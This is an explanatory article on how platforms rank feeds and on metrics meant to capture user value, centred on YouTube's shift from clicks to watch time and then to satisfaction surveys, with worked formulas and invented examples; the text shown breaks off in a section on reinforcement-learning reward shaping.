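# Platform metrics meant to capture user value: YouTube's satisfaction surveys and Facebook's meaningful social interactions

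## How a ranked feed chooses what to show

YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X all rely on recommender systems, algorithms that select and order content for each user. Most of these systems rank videos and posts largely by predicted engagement, meaning any recorded action such as clicks, likes, comments, shares or time spent watching. Several companies have tried to replace or correct engagement with measures closer to what users value. The two best-documented attempts are YouTube's move from watch time to surveys of viewer satisfaction and Facebook's 2018 metric of "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). MSI is a weighted count of likes, reactions, comments and shares, adjusted for how close the people involved are. Newer systems use models that estimate how a person would answer a survey question about a video or post.

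A platform can count what people do, but it cannot directly observe what they value. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021), a study of Twitter (now X), treats value as something researchers can only infer from evidence, as social scientists do with quality of life or political ideology. Engagement supplies some of that evidence, but a person may reply to a post out of anger, click on it only to find out more, or keep watching out of temptation. An explicit like is stronger evidence of value than a click.

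The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* gives a practical reason for ranking by engagement. A company may want advertising revenue or satisfied users who come back, but these aims are of little help in choosing which post to show one person at one moment, because there is no good way to trace so small a choice to its long-term result. Engagement data arrive immediately and for every item shown, so engineers use them as a proxy for the larger aims, generally knowing that the proxy is imperfect.

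### From candidates to a sorted list

Running the most accurate models on every available item would take far too long, so platforms narrow the pool of candidates in stages. Lada, Wang and Yan (2021), all managers at Facebook, described its process in *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* The system collects more than a thousand posts per person from friends, groups and pages, including some left unseen on earlier visits, and a light model cuts them to about 500 for full scoring. Instagram's Explore page draws on billions of items. According to Meta (2023), a light model ranks thousands of candidates and passes the top 100 to a heavier one. Meta trains the light model to predict which items the heavier model would rank near the top, so the final stage's objective already influences which items reach it.

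Next, a model estimates the probability that the user will take each of several actions on each candidate item, mostly from how similar users have responded to similar items. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found that the default model in the code X released in 2025 predicts 15 kinds of engagement for each post. Some models also predict quantities, such as how many seconds a person will spend on a post. Individual predictions are rather weak. The Knight Institute reports that people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. The models do better in aggregate, at finding items that many people or a particular niche will respond to.

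The system then needs one number per item. The formula that produces it is the value function, which engineers also call a value model. Its usual form is a weighted sum:

score(u, i) = Σₐ wₐ · P(a | u, i) + Σₖ vₖ · Qₖ(i)

Here u is the user and i the item. P(a | u, i) is the predicted probability that the user takes action a, and wₐ is the weight on that action. Qₖ(i) is a quality score for the item, which is the same for every user, and vₖ is its weight. Unwelcome actions get negative weights. For example, the formula Meta published for Explore subtracts a term for the probability that the viewer will ask to see less of something. The sum can also include a predicted survey answer. The system then sorts the candidates from highest to lowest score.

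The weights matter because the predictions often rank the same posts differently. Lada and colleagues gave the example of a user who is more likely to like a friend's running video than an article about the Milky Way, but more likely to comment on the article. The invented figures below show the same pattern for two videos, with the weight on likes fixed at 1.

| | P(like) | P(comment) | Quality score | Score, comment weight 2 | Score, comment weight 5 | Score, comment weight 5 and quality weight 0.1 |
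|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle repair lesson | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Clip of a heated argument | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

The repair lesson ranks first with a comment weight of 2, and the argument ranks first with a weight of 5. They tie at a weight of 3, where both videos score 0.13. Adding a modest quality term puts the lesson back on top. The videos, the viewer and the predictions stay the same throughout. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) distinguishes predicting a reaction, which is a forecasting task, from deciding how much that reaction is worth, which is a judgment by the platform. It reports that X's 2023 weights included 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like, so one predicted reply counted as much as 27 predicted likes.

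Their main objection is to adding the predictions together. In a weighted sum, enough of one predicted action can always make up for the absence of another, and the weights determine how much is enough. Instagram (2020) described an alternative value function that multiplies powers of probabilities, including the probability that the viewer will *not* mark the post as uninteresting. If that probability is close to zero, the whole score is close to zero, however high the predicted probability of a like. Still, the weighted sum seems to be the norm. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, describes the core of a ranking algorithm as typically a linear combination of engagement predictions, often with hundreds of further terms and adjustments.

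The same weights can also affect people very differently. For someone who rarely comments, every comment prediction is near zero, so the comment weight barely matters. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Baseline and Incremental* that on Instagram's feed, the like prediction had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the viewer's past rate of liking. Much of the prediction therefore reflects the viewer's habits rather than anything particular to the post.

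Sorting is rarely the last step. Facebook applies rules to stop several videos from appearing in a row, and Explore can separate posts by the same author. By default, X's 2025 code multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if it is a reply and by 0.75 again if the viewer does not follow the account, so a reply from an unfollowed account keeps 0.5625 of its original score. X can set other values on its own servers. Bekavac and Mayer counted 30 ranking weights in that release, all with a default of zero, so outsiders could tell from the code which actions X predicts but not which of them raise a post. Leaked documents matter so much to the study of ranking in large part because of gaps like this.

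### What a platform can measure

Retention is whether users keep coming back, counted as daily users, sessions (separate visits) or next-day returns. It is measured for each user, whereas engagement is measured for each item. Chen and colleagues regard sessions as the measure hardest to inflate by reordering a feed, because each session is a separate decision to return. Retention is closer than a click to what a company ultimately wants, but it is a poor guide to single items. A person who returns on Tuesday may have seen hundreds of posts on Monday, and the record doesn't show which of them brought the person back.

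Quality scores come from paid raters, classifiers trained on human labels, or fixed rules. They may be positive, such as for informativeness, or negative, such as for spam. Because a quality score is the same for every viewer, someone at the company has to decide what counts as good, which is a more openly editorial choice than counting likes.

In an item-level survey, a platform asks users about a single item, with a question such as "Was this video worth your time?" Platforms usually survey a random sample of users, which Cunningham and colleagues consider an advantage because a small fraction of users often accounts for most engagement. Almost all combinations of user and video have no survey answer, so a platform that wants to rank by survey answers needs a survey prediction model, which estimates how a user would have answered if asked about an item. Wording also affects the answers.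 Workshop participants reported that users often gave significantly different answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?"

A user-level survey asks about a person's overall experience, satisfaction or well-being. It may come closer to measuring what people care about, but its answers aren't tied to particular items, so engineers mostly use it to evaluate a whole system after the fact. Even then, most ranking changes affect overall satisfaction too little for an experiment to detect reliably.

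User controls are settings and buttons that let people direct their own feeds, such as those for following an account, blocking a user or muting a word. Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system* lists a "Not Interested" option and "Tune Your Algorithm", which lets users name the kinds of content they want more or less of. Likes can also affect future recommendations, but Cunningham and colleagues classify them as engagement, partly because other people can see them. On most platforms at the workshop, at most a few percent of users used any ranking control other than following.

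### Four things "optimizing a metric" can mean

A goal metric is a number a team or company uses to judge its success, and it doesn't have to appear in the formula that ranks items. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a company can pursue a metric, and "Facebook optimized MSI" would mean something different at each.

| Level | Use of the metric | Usual period | What "Facebook optimized MSI" would mean |
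|---|---|---|---|
| Value function | Scores each item for each user | Every time a feed loads | Posts rank higher if the model expects them to draw likes, comments and shares |
| Launch decision | Decides whether a product change ships | 1 to 2 weeks | Managers approve changes that raise MSI in a test |
| Holdout comparison | Judges a team's combined changes | 6 to 12 months | A team succeeds if its users produce more MSI than users without its changes |
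| Company target | Tracks the business as a whole | Continuous | Executives want total MSI across Facebook to rise |

A company could use MSI to decide which product changes to launch but not to rank posts, or the reverse. For example, it might launch a more prominent comment box because a test showed that the box raised MSI, without changing the ranking formula.

Companies use A/B tests to decide whether to launch a change. They give the changed product to randomly chosen users and compare them with the rest. Because the users are chosen at random, a difference larger than random variation would produce is an effect of the change. The metric used to approve a launch can differ from the quantity in the ranking formula. Chen and colleagues give an example from Instagram, which added a term to the formula that predicts whether a viewer will tap "See more" to request similar posts. The company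 approved the term because it raised a measure of interest in posts from unfollowed accounts by 0.63%, although it reduced time spent in the feed by 0.118%.

A test of a week or two can miss what happens later. Instagram launched another new term in its formula after a test showed a 0.066% gain in sessions. After about eight weeks of adjustments to the rest of the formula, a new experiment found no detectable effect on sessions. Companies therefore also keep a holdout, a random group of users who stay on the old system, often for months, for comparison. But holdout users and everyone else draw on the same supply of posts, so if publishers change what they make to suit a new formula, both groups see the result and the comparison largely misses it.

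The levels also influence one another through the choice of weights. Meta described using Bayesian optimization, an automated search in which engineers specify the weights to adjust, a goal metric to raise, and limits on how far other metrics may fall. The software then tries combinations on live users, sometimes for more than a month. Changing the goal metric can therefore change the value function even if nobody edits the weights by hand. Ideally the goal would be long-term retention, but finding the weights that maximize it takes many large, long experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues report that there is no consensus on the best method.

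### Preferences and Goodhart's law

Economists distinguish stated preferences, what people say they want, from revealed preferences, what their behavior suggests they want. Ranking by engagement relies on revealed preferences, and ranking by surveys relies on stated ones. Both are imperfect evidence of what a person values. If someone watches an hour of celebrity gossip and then rates it poorly, the behavior and the rating alone do not show whether they gave in to temptation or chose the more respectable answer.

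Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people optimize it. Suppose a feed gives comments little weight, and engineers notice that comments tend to accompany posts people value, so they raise the weight. The top of the feed then fills with posts predicted to draw comments, including some that do so by starting quarrels, and publishers who track their own figures have a reason to make more of them. The engineers had checked the correlation only in the old feed. Writers on the law distinguish several variants by their causes. Besides clicks and comments, the law also applies to a predicted five-star rating, because video makers can learn what raises it.

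## YouTube moves from clicks to watch time, 2011 to 2016

YouTube ran into Goodhart's law when it optimized for views. When the engineer Cristos Goodrow took over search and recommendations in early 2011, the team put views above everything else and had built a recommendation algorithm to maximize clicks. According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), view counts surged, and the team at first saw this as success. Then it studied how people were using the site and found that many viewers were hopping quickly from one video to the next instead of finishing long ones.

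### Why clicks failed

A click shows that a video's title and thumbnail (the small preview image) looked promising, but not whether the video was what the viewer wanted. *On YouTube's Recommendation System*, Goodrow's 2021 post on YouTube's blog, gives the example of someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match in 2011. The viewer clicks on what looks like footage of the match and finds a person in a bedroom talking about it. The next recommendation leads to another fan talking, and this continues until the viewer reaches the footage. If that takes five clicks, YouTube counts five views, four of them for videos the viewer didn't want. A better system would have offered the footage first, and YouTube would have counted only one view.

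In August 2012 YouTube acknowledged in *Why We Focus on Watch Time* that its old system had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, and it joked about thumbnails showing cleavage. Video makers had gamed YouTube's suggestions, including the "Reply Girls," whom Goodrow discussed in an interview with WNYC Studios. He compared the old approach to a camera salesperson who recommends whatever most people buy. He argued that it would be better if customers told the store afterward how much they liked the camera, and he presented watch time as that kind of signal. The comparison makes watch time look better than it is, because customers who report how much they like a camera are answering a survey, whereas watch time, like clicks, is a record of behavior.

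### The switch in 2012

In September 2011 Goodrow sent YouTube's leaders an email titled "Watch time, and only watch time." He proposed that, other things being equal, the company should try to increase the time people spent watching. He and Susan Wojcicki, who became YouTube's chief executive in 2014, tell the story in *Stretch*, a chapter of the investor John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters* (2018). Colleagues had reasons to object. Google had designed its search engine to send people to other sites as fast as possible, so keeping them watching seemed to go against the parent company's purpose. Creators cared about views. YouTube also showed ads only before videos at the time, so fewer videos started would mean less revenue, at least at first.

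Goodrow made his case with two imaginary videos on how to tie a bow tie. One teaches the knot clearly in a minute. The other is ten minutes long and full of jokes, and viewers may or may not know the knot by the end. He wanted YouTube to rank the ten-minute video first. He argued that viewers are happier watching even two minutes of a ten-minute video than all of a one-minute video. The case for watch time rested heavily on this claim, which Goodrow treated as true by definition rather than as something to test.

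He won the argument after six months. On March 15, 2012, YouTube launched recommendations optimized for watch time, and views immediately fell about 20%. In October YouTube began adjusting its search results in the same way, and described the experimental results as "less clicking, more watching."

The company accepted the fall because it no longer regarded views as a good estimate of value. Goodrow reasoned that if people kept watching a video, they were probably getting more from it. There was also a commercial argument that longer viewing would eventually create more room for ads, and that ad revenue would attract more creators, whose videos would attract more viewers. YouTube made both arguments in an August 2012 post and noted that the average household still watched several hours of television a day.

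The early evidence was encouraging but incomplete. Goodrow told Business Insider that as many people were visiting the site as before and that watch time was rising significantly. The same article put the average watch time at four minutes by May, up from one minute a year earlier. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported a much smaller rise, from 3.39 minutes per video in January 2012 to 3.95, and a fall in both views and total time on the site. YouTube, however, said that total watch time rose immediately. Figures from the measurement company comScore, reported in VideoNuze's *YouTube's Monthly Time Per Viewer Has Been a Roller Coaster Ride*, support part of the company's account. YouTube's share of online video views dropped to 33.2% in September 2012, the lowest in more than three years, while time per viewer had risen over the past year.

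Average time per view is the weakest of these measures, because it rises whenever people make fewer mistaken clicks. Suppose the Wimbledon fan spends 10 seconds on each of four unwanted videos and 5 minutes on the footage. The five views average 68 seconds. If YouTube recommends the footage first, the average rises to 300 seconds, although total viewing falls by about 12%. The fan is better off because the search is shorter, but total watch time does not capture this benefit.

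Public evidence on retention is also limited. Cunningham and colleagues cite Goodrow's 2021 post as evidence of a long-term increase in retention after the switch, but he gave no retention figure in that post.

### A billion hours a day

In November 2012 YouTube made watch time a company target. Shishir Mehrotra, who led its technology side, announced a goal of one billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. Goodrow described this as a tenfold increase. YouTube's August figure of more than 4 billion hours a month is about 130 million a day, which would make the increase closer to eightfold. To make the goal seem achievable, Mehrotra pointed out that a billion hours was less than 20% of the time the world spent watching television.

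Once YouTube had set its watch-time target, Goodrow recalled, his team never did anything without measuring the effect on watch time. A change that might slow progress toward the target needed a careful estimate of the loss and agreement within the company. In 2016 engineers looked for gains as small as 0.2% and found around 150 such improvements. If each had added exactly 0.2% and the gains had compounded, watch time would have risen by about 35%. Gains that small don't always last, as Instagram found when its increase in sessions disappeared within weeks.

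Wojcicki supported the goal when she arrived in 2014, but she called it a religion at YouTube and feared it could do harm if it wasn't managed carefully. Daily watch time is the number of daily viewers times the average time each spends watching, so a million people watching for an hour produce the same total as half a million watching for two. Wojcicki thought YouTube was doing well at increasing time per viewer but had more room to grow by attracting new viewers than by getting teenage boys to watch twice as much.

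YouTube reached a billion hours in the fall of 2016, ahead of schedule. Goodrow announced the milestone the following February in *You know what's cool?* (2017) and wrote that it represented people's enjoyment of the videos, but the total did not measure how much of the viewing people had enjoyed.

### How the system predicted watch time

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016), a paper by three Google engineers, explains in technical detail how YouTube ranked videos by watch time. According to the paper, the ranking objective was generally a simple function of expected watch time per impression. An impression is one appearance of a video's thumbnail on someone's screen. Most impressions don't lead to a click, so their watch time is zero.

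To predict this quantity, the engineers adapted logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome such as a click. They weighted each clicked impression by the time the person then spent watching and gave each unclicked impression a weight of 1.

Suppose a group of similar impressions contains N in total, of which k led to clicks, and let Tᵢ be the minutes watched after click i. For this group, the model chooses the p that minimizes the penalty

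L = −Σᵢ Tᵢ · log p − (N − k) · log(1 − p)

Ordinary logistic regression would have 1 in place of each Tᵢ, and p would then be the click rate. Setting the derivative of L to zero gives

p / (1 − p) = Σᵢ Tᵢ / (N − k)

The left side is the odds. Let E[T] be the average watch time over all N impressions and P = k/N be the click rate. Dividing the top and bottom of the right side by N gives

odds = E[T] / (1 − P)

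When P is small, this is approximately E[T] · (1 + P), which is close to E[T]. The learned odds therefore approximate expected watch time. The table applies the formula to three invented videos, each with 1,000 impressions.

| | Clicks | Minutes watched per click | Total minutes | Learned odds | Actual minutes per impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading thumbnail | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 50/900 = 0.056 | 0.050 |
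| One-minute bow-tie lesson | 60 | 1 | 60 | 60/940 = 0.064 | 0.060 |
| Ten-minute comic lesson | 40 | 5 | 200 | 200/960 = 0.208 | 0.200 |

The misleading video would rank first by clicks but ranks last by the learned odds. But the comic lesson also scores more than three times as high as the short one, even though everyone who clicked on the short one watched it to the end. The one-minute lesson would need 200 clicks, five times as many as the comic lesson received, to accumulate the same 200 minutes. The formula therefore produces the ranking Goodrow preferred for his two bow-tie videos.

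In practice, YouTube used a neural network instead of sorting impressions into groups. The network combined hundreds of features, including how many videos the viewer had already watched from the same channel. It output a number x, and YouTube used the odds, eˣ, as the video's score.

The engineers tested the weighting on data from the following day. They took pairs of impressions from the same page, one clicked and one not, and checked which the model scored higher. If it scored the unclicked one higher, they counted the clicked video's watch time as mispredicted. Giving all training examples equal weight increased this error by 4.1%. Weighting therefore improved predictions of watch time, but the test can't show that viewers valued the recommendations more, because the error is measured in minutes watched.

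The formula was also narrower than the aim YouTube had announced in its August 2012 post, where it told creators that it wanted videos that contributed to a longer viewing session, including whatever people watched next. The weights in the 2016 paper counted only the time spent on the clicked video.

### How creators responded

The change hurt some creators immediately. Goodrow remembered a call from a man who had quit his job to make videos that Goodrow considered misleading. The man said he would have to go back to work because he could no longer pay his mortgage.

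By August 2012, five months after the launch, other creators were changing the length of their videos to try to suit the new system. Some made them shorter so that viewers would watch a larger share of each one. YouTube called this share the retention rate, though "retention" can also mean users coming back to a site. Others made their videos longer, assuming that this would produce more watch time. YouTube warned that neither tactic would necessarily work, because shortening a video didn't make it more likely to appear and a long one could lose its audience partway through.

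Outsiders had to guess at the details. When the change reached search that October, Search Engine Roundtable's *Time Watched Now A YouTube Search Ranking Factor* (2012) supposed that a video's ranking depended on the share of it that people watched. That would favor short videos over the long ones that would benefit from a ranking based on total minutes.

The new system also helped creators whose videos already suited it. A video maker writing about the search change on the blog Will Video for Food pointed to two daily vloggers, CharlesTrippy and the Shaytards, who had worked out the advantages of long videos two or three years earlier. Their loyal fans watched 10 to 15 minutes a day, as they would a reality show. More long videos at the top of YouTube's results could therefore reflect both a change in how YouTube ranked existing videos and a change in what creators made.

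There is less evidence that creators delayed what viewers came for to keep them watching. The bow-tie example shows the incentive, since a viewer who learns the knot in the first minute has less reason to stay for the other nine. Tubular Labs' *The Video Marketer's Guide to Watch Time* (2017) called watch time the main ranking factor on YouTube and urged marketers to keep people watching beyond the first click. But making viewers wait could backfire. A slow-building joke video by the Will Video for Food blogger had dropped sharply in search results over the previous year, and the blogger suspected that casual viewers lost patience and left. The blogger's cute kitten video, which people tended to keep watching, had risen to first place.

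Clicks still mattered. Expected watch time per impression equals the click rate multiplied by the average time watched after a click, so raising either by 10% raises the score by 10%. Tubefilter's *Reverse Engineering The YouTube Algorithm* (2017) drew this lesson from the engineers' paper and told creators that a great title and thumbnail were the surest way to get someone to start watching. Wilson's *Clickbait Works!* later analyzed click-through data that YouTube began giving creators in 2018. It found that videos with higher click-through rates got more views, but found little or no evidence that videos with longer average watch time did. The link between click-through rate and views is partly arithmetic, because every click from a recommendation adds a view.

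Watch time seems to have made clickbait that disappoints people within seconds less profitable. Creators could still use sensational titles and thumbnails for videos that people would go on to watch. Derek Muller, who runs the science channel Veritasium, openly defended this practice. When Lex Fridman asked about it on his podcast in 2020, Goodrow compared it to putting an attractive cover on a good popular science book, but added that YouTube suppressed thumbnails and titles that went too far.

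### Demoting tabloid videos

Some sensational videos held people's attention. According to Goodrow's 2021 post, YouTube noticed in 2015 that tabloid-style content was appearing on people's homepages and took steps to demote it. One example in *Stretch* was a video called "World's Worst Parents," with a thumbnail of a baby in a pot on a stove.

Three weeks after YouTube stopped recommending such videos, watch time was down by 0.5%. The company kept the policy because it believed the change was better for viewers and reduced clickbait. After three months, watch time in the affected group had risen above its starting point. Cunningham and colleagues, who cite Doerr's book for this test, describe the later increase as relative to a holdout. In his 2021 post, Goodrow reported only the later increase, which he put at 0.5% over two and a half months compared with placing no limits on such content.

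These accounts are compatible and probably describe the same test. The 0.5% increase could be the final level or the average over the whole period. If it was the average, and the first three weeks averaged −0.5%, the remaining eight or so weeks must have averaged nearly +0.9%. Neither account gives the number of users or the margin of error, which matters for effects this small.

The timing matters more than the exact size because three weeks is longer than a typical launch test, so a team that approved only changes that raised watch time would have rejected this one. Demoting a tempting video lowers watch time immediately, because people no longer see something they would have watched, while any benefit takes longer to appear. Goodrow's explanation was that people sought out more satisfying videos once the gruesome ones were harder to find. The recommendation system may also have needed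 time to adjust, since its predictions depend on what people have recently watched. The published figures don't separate these explanations.

The short test was misleading even by YouTube's own measure, so a better metric alone would not have fixed it. Cunningham and colleagues report a slower reversal at Facebook, where a random group of users had fewer quality terms in their ranking formula. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Both cases suggest that short tests can undervalue quality, although two examples are too few to tell how often this happens.

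### Why YouTube found watch time insufficient

The engineers who built the 2016 system acknowledged that they rarely observed whether viewers were satisfied. Watch time identified videos that people abandoned better than clicks did, but it was much less useful for identifying videos that people finished but regretted watching.

In his 2021 post, Goodrow described staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking. He told Fridman about flipping through television channels at night and ending up with the action film *Under Siege 2*. If someone had asked him the next day, he would have said he wished he had gone to bed or read a book. Hours spent this way on YouTube counted in full toward watch time, even if the viewer later regretted them.

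Wojcicki said in Doerr's book that watching either of two videos for ten minutes adds the same watch time, but one may leave the viewer happier. To account for this difference, YouTube eventually began surveying viewers and counting time on highly rated videos as "valued watch time."

By 2021 Goodrow had also changed his answer to the bow-tie problem. A creator asked whether it was better for someone to watch half of a five-minute video or three minutes of a ten-minute one. Ten years earlier he would have favored the ten-minute video for the extra 30 seconds. Now he said it depended on which video the viewer was more likely to find satisfying (Tubefilter, 2021).

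## YouTube adds satisfaction surveys, 2016 onward

YouTube began asking viewers how satisfied they were because watch time couldn't show which of two videos a viewer would find more satisfying. Jim McFadden, a YouTube software engineer, said the idea came after he watched some especially good videos, including a commencement speech by the novelist David Foster Wallace. Nothing in the company's data showed how much he had liked the speech. McFadden also worried that people who spent hours each night on sports highlights, comedy clips and makeup tutorials felt they had wasted the time.

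### A gradual change

The date of YouTube's turn toward satisfaction is less clear than that of its switch to watch time. *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reports that a spokeswoman said in 2019 that the company had changed its recommendation algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction." Arab News, which carried McFadden's account in late 2017, reported that a survey-based feature had gone live in January 2017. The dates are close enough that both statements may describe the same change.

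In 2017 YouTube was surveying nearly 10% of its users. One version of the survey asked whether a video from the past week was "one of the best," "great," "about average," "poor" or "one of the worst." Asking about the past week gave people time to reflect, which could matter in cases like Goodrow's late-night action film, where the regret came the next day. YouTube also put less weight on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, because people use them for different reasons. Recommendations accounted for 70% of watch time by then, up from 40% in early 2014, so changing how YouTube chose them could affect most viewing on the site.

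The surveys affected how YouTube ranked videos, but its chief goal, according to Arab News, was still to maximize viewing time.

YouTube introduced two internal metrics in the two years before April 2019, people familiar with its plans told Bergen and Shaw. One was the total time people spent on the site, including time spent reading and posting comments. The other was "quality watch time," which YouTube hoped would identify videos that did something more constructive than hold people's attention. The new metrics influenced recommendations, search results, advertising and payments to creators, but YouTube had not yet settled how quality watch time would work. It declined to discuss either metric and did not say whether it had abandoned watch time as a goal.

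In his 2021 post on YouTube's blog, Goodrow defined "valued watch time" as time spent on videos that viewers consider valuable. He didn't say whether this was the finished version of quality watch time. Later that year, he told creators in a question-and-answer session that satisfaction was the most important thing for recommendations "after responsibility," YouTube's term for limiting harmful and misleading videos. He also said that people tend to be more satisfied when they watch more of a video, but that a short portion is sometimes enough. Tubefilter summarized the session in *YouTube’s VP Of Engineering Just Answered Creators’ Recommendation Algorithm FAQs*.

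YouTube's current help page for creators lists two goals for its recommendation algorithm: helping each viewer find videos they want to watch, and maximizing long-term viewer satisfaction. These goals can conflict, since viewers may later regret a video they wanted to watch, and the page does not explain how YouTube balances them. The page lists survey answers as one of many signals, alongside viewing history, searches, likes, shares and comments. Search Engine Journal's *How YouTube’s Recommendation System Works In 2025* (2025) covers an interview in which Todd Beaupré, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery, said the company estimates satisfaction from likes, dislikes and surveys together.

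### How YouTube counts valued watch time

YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars. Unless they give it three stars, YouTube also asks why they chose that rating. A viewer who rated a video highly might say it was inspirational or meaningful. YouTube counts watch time as valued only when the rating is four or five stars. Someone who gives five stars to a 10-minute video, four to a 20-minute video and three to a 30-minute video has 60 minutes of watch time but only 30 minutes of valued watch time.

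Under the cutoff, a three-star rating contributes nothing, just like a one-star rating, and a four-star rating counts as much as a five-star one. Suppose everyone gives one video three stars, while half the audience gives another video five stars and the rest give it one. Both average three stars, but only the second video produces any valued watch time.

Most views have no rating, so YouTube trained a model to predict the missing survey answers. The company keeps some real answers out of the training data and compares them with the model's predictions to check that the model hasn't just memorized its training examples. The survey answers also help YouTube interpret other behavior. Goodrow gave the example of a person who shares every video, even those they rate one or two stars, and said the system learns to give that person's shares little weight.

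YouTube has not published a formula for valued watch time when there is no rating. One natural estimate multiplies the minutes watched by the predicted probability of a four- or five-star rating. In the earlier bow-tie example, the one-minute lesson received 60 minutes of viewing and the ten-minute comic lesson received 200. If viewers would rate 90% of the time on the short lesson highly but only 60% of the time on the comic one, the short lesson has 54 minutes of valued watch time and the comic lesson has 120. The comic lesson's total would stay higher unless its share fell below 27%. Valued watch time therefore reduces the advantage of long videos that disappoint people, but it still rewards length when viewers are reasonably happy.

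### Separate predictions for engagement and satisfaction

In *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues at Google (2019) described how YouTube chose videos to show beside the one a person was watching. Their system scored a few hundred candidates by making several predictions about each. They grouped the predictions into engagement objectives, such as clicks and time spent, and satisfaction objectives, such as likes, dismissals and ratings. Google therefore treats a like as a sign of satisfaction, although it is also a form of engagement. When YouTube reports that it optimizes satisfaction, it may mean signals such as likes as well as survey answers.

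The system combined the predictions by what the engineers called weighted multiplication, probably similar to the product of powers that Instagram described. The engineers adjusted the weights by hand to get the best results on both engagement and satisfaction, so YouTube still decided how much a predicted rating counted.

Most of the paper is about a technical problem with making so many predictions at once. Sharing a neural network's early layers among all the tasks saves computation, but tasks that have little in common can interfere with one another. Zhao and colleagues added several small subnetworks, called experts, and let each task learn its own mixture of them. They found that the satisfaction tasks tended to rely heavily on a few experts.

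In a live test on YouTube, the version with eight experts raised time spent on recommended videos by 0.45% and survey ratings by 3.07%. The test compared ways of building the model, and the baseline also predicted several objectives, so these figures don't measure the benefit of adding satisfaction to the ranking. The eight-expert model was also larger than the baseline. Enlarging the old design to the same size raised survey ratings by 1.89%, about three-fifths of the full gain.

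YouTube has continued to predict different actions separately. *Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models* (2026) describes a recent change to the same watch-next system. Engineers added predictions of likes, dislikes, subscriptions and continued viewing that did not depend on the person having watched the video. These predictions improve the shared parts of the model during training, but YouTube doesn't use them directly to rank videos.

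### Correcting for who answers

Held-back survey answers can show whether a model predicts the ratings of people who respond, but not whether it works for people who ignore the surveys, as almost everyone does. In *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (2020), Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues reported a response rate of roughly 2% on a large commercial platform. All of them worked at Google, but they did not name the platform.

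Satisfied viewers were more likely to answer the surveys, so a model trained only on the answers would learn from too many of them. The team corrected for this with inverse propensity weighting, which gives more weight to the kinds of people and situations that are underrepresented in the data. A propensity is the probability that a particular viewer will answer a survey about a particular video. If that probability is 1%, each answer gets a weight of 1/0.01, or 100, so it represents 100 surveys.

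In a hypothetical survey, YouTube asks 1,000 fans of a channel and 1,000 casual viewers about the same video, and 2% of the combined group respond.

| | Fans | Casual viewers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys shown | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Satisfied viewers | 800 | 400 | 1,200 (60%) |
| Response rate | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Answers received | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Satisfied answers | 24 | 4 | 28 (70% of answers) |
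| Weight per answer | 33.3 | 100 | |
| Satisfied answers after weighting | 800 | 400 | 1,200 (60%) |

Of the raw answers, 70% report satisfaction. Weighting recovers the true figure of 60% by making the 10 answers from casual viewers count as much in total as the 30 from fans.

Google's system applied the same idea to training a model instead of calculating an average. With sⱼ as the rating in answer j, ŝⱼ as the model's prediction and pⱼ as the estimated probability of receiving that answer, training minimizes

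L = Σⱼ (1/pⱼ) · error(sⱼ, ŝⱼ)

A second part of the same neural network estimates pⱼ from features of the viewer, the video and the setting, such as the device and time of day. It is trained on both the surveys people answered and those they ignored.

Large weights make the results less stable. In the example, changing one casual viewer's answer from satisfied to dissatisfied moves the estimate by 5 percentage points, while changing one fan's answer moves it by less than 2. Christakopoulou and colleagues therefore limit the weights. Capping them at 50 in the example would give an estimate of about 67%, which is still too high but depends less on a few people's answers.

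The method also can't correct for differences that the response model doesn't detect. Suppose the casual viewers who liked the video are more likely to answer than those who didn't, so that 6 of the 10 casual answers are positive instead of 4. The response rate is still 1% and the weight is still 100, but the weighted estimate is now 70%. To find the mistake, the company would need to know what the viewers who didn't answer thought.

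The live experiment was nevertheless encouraging. The team compared the new model with one that ignored response bias, across groups with different survey response rates. Unsatisfying engagement fell overall under the new model, with the largest reductions in groups that rarely answered surveys. The lowest of these groups answered fewer than 0.84% of surveys. Unsatisfying engagement rose slightly in the group that answered most often, which responded to between 2.6% and 4.8% of surveys. This is what one would expect if the old model had served frequent responders at the expense of everyone else. Other companies face the same problem, and *USM* (2024), which describes survey models for another video recommendation system, uses the same kind of weighting.

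### Rewarding predicted satisfaction

Google researchers also used predicted survey answers to train the system that chooses videos. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2021) began with more than two million ratings from a commercial platform. People who gave higher ratings had typically watched or read more of the item, but those who finished about the same share of an item often gave very different ratings. Participants in a Mozilla study described one reason for this kind of mismatch. They had watched "guilty pleasures" and clickbait that they didn't want YouTube to recommend again.

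REINFORCE is a reinforcement-learning algorithm, meaning that it learns from rewards. It makes a recommendation more likely in the future if high rewards followed it in the past. The total reward from time t is

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

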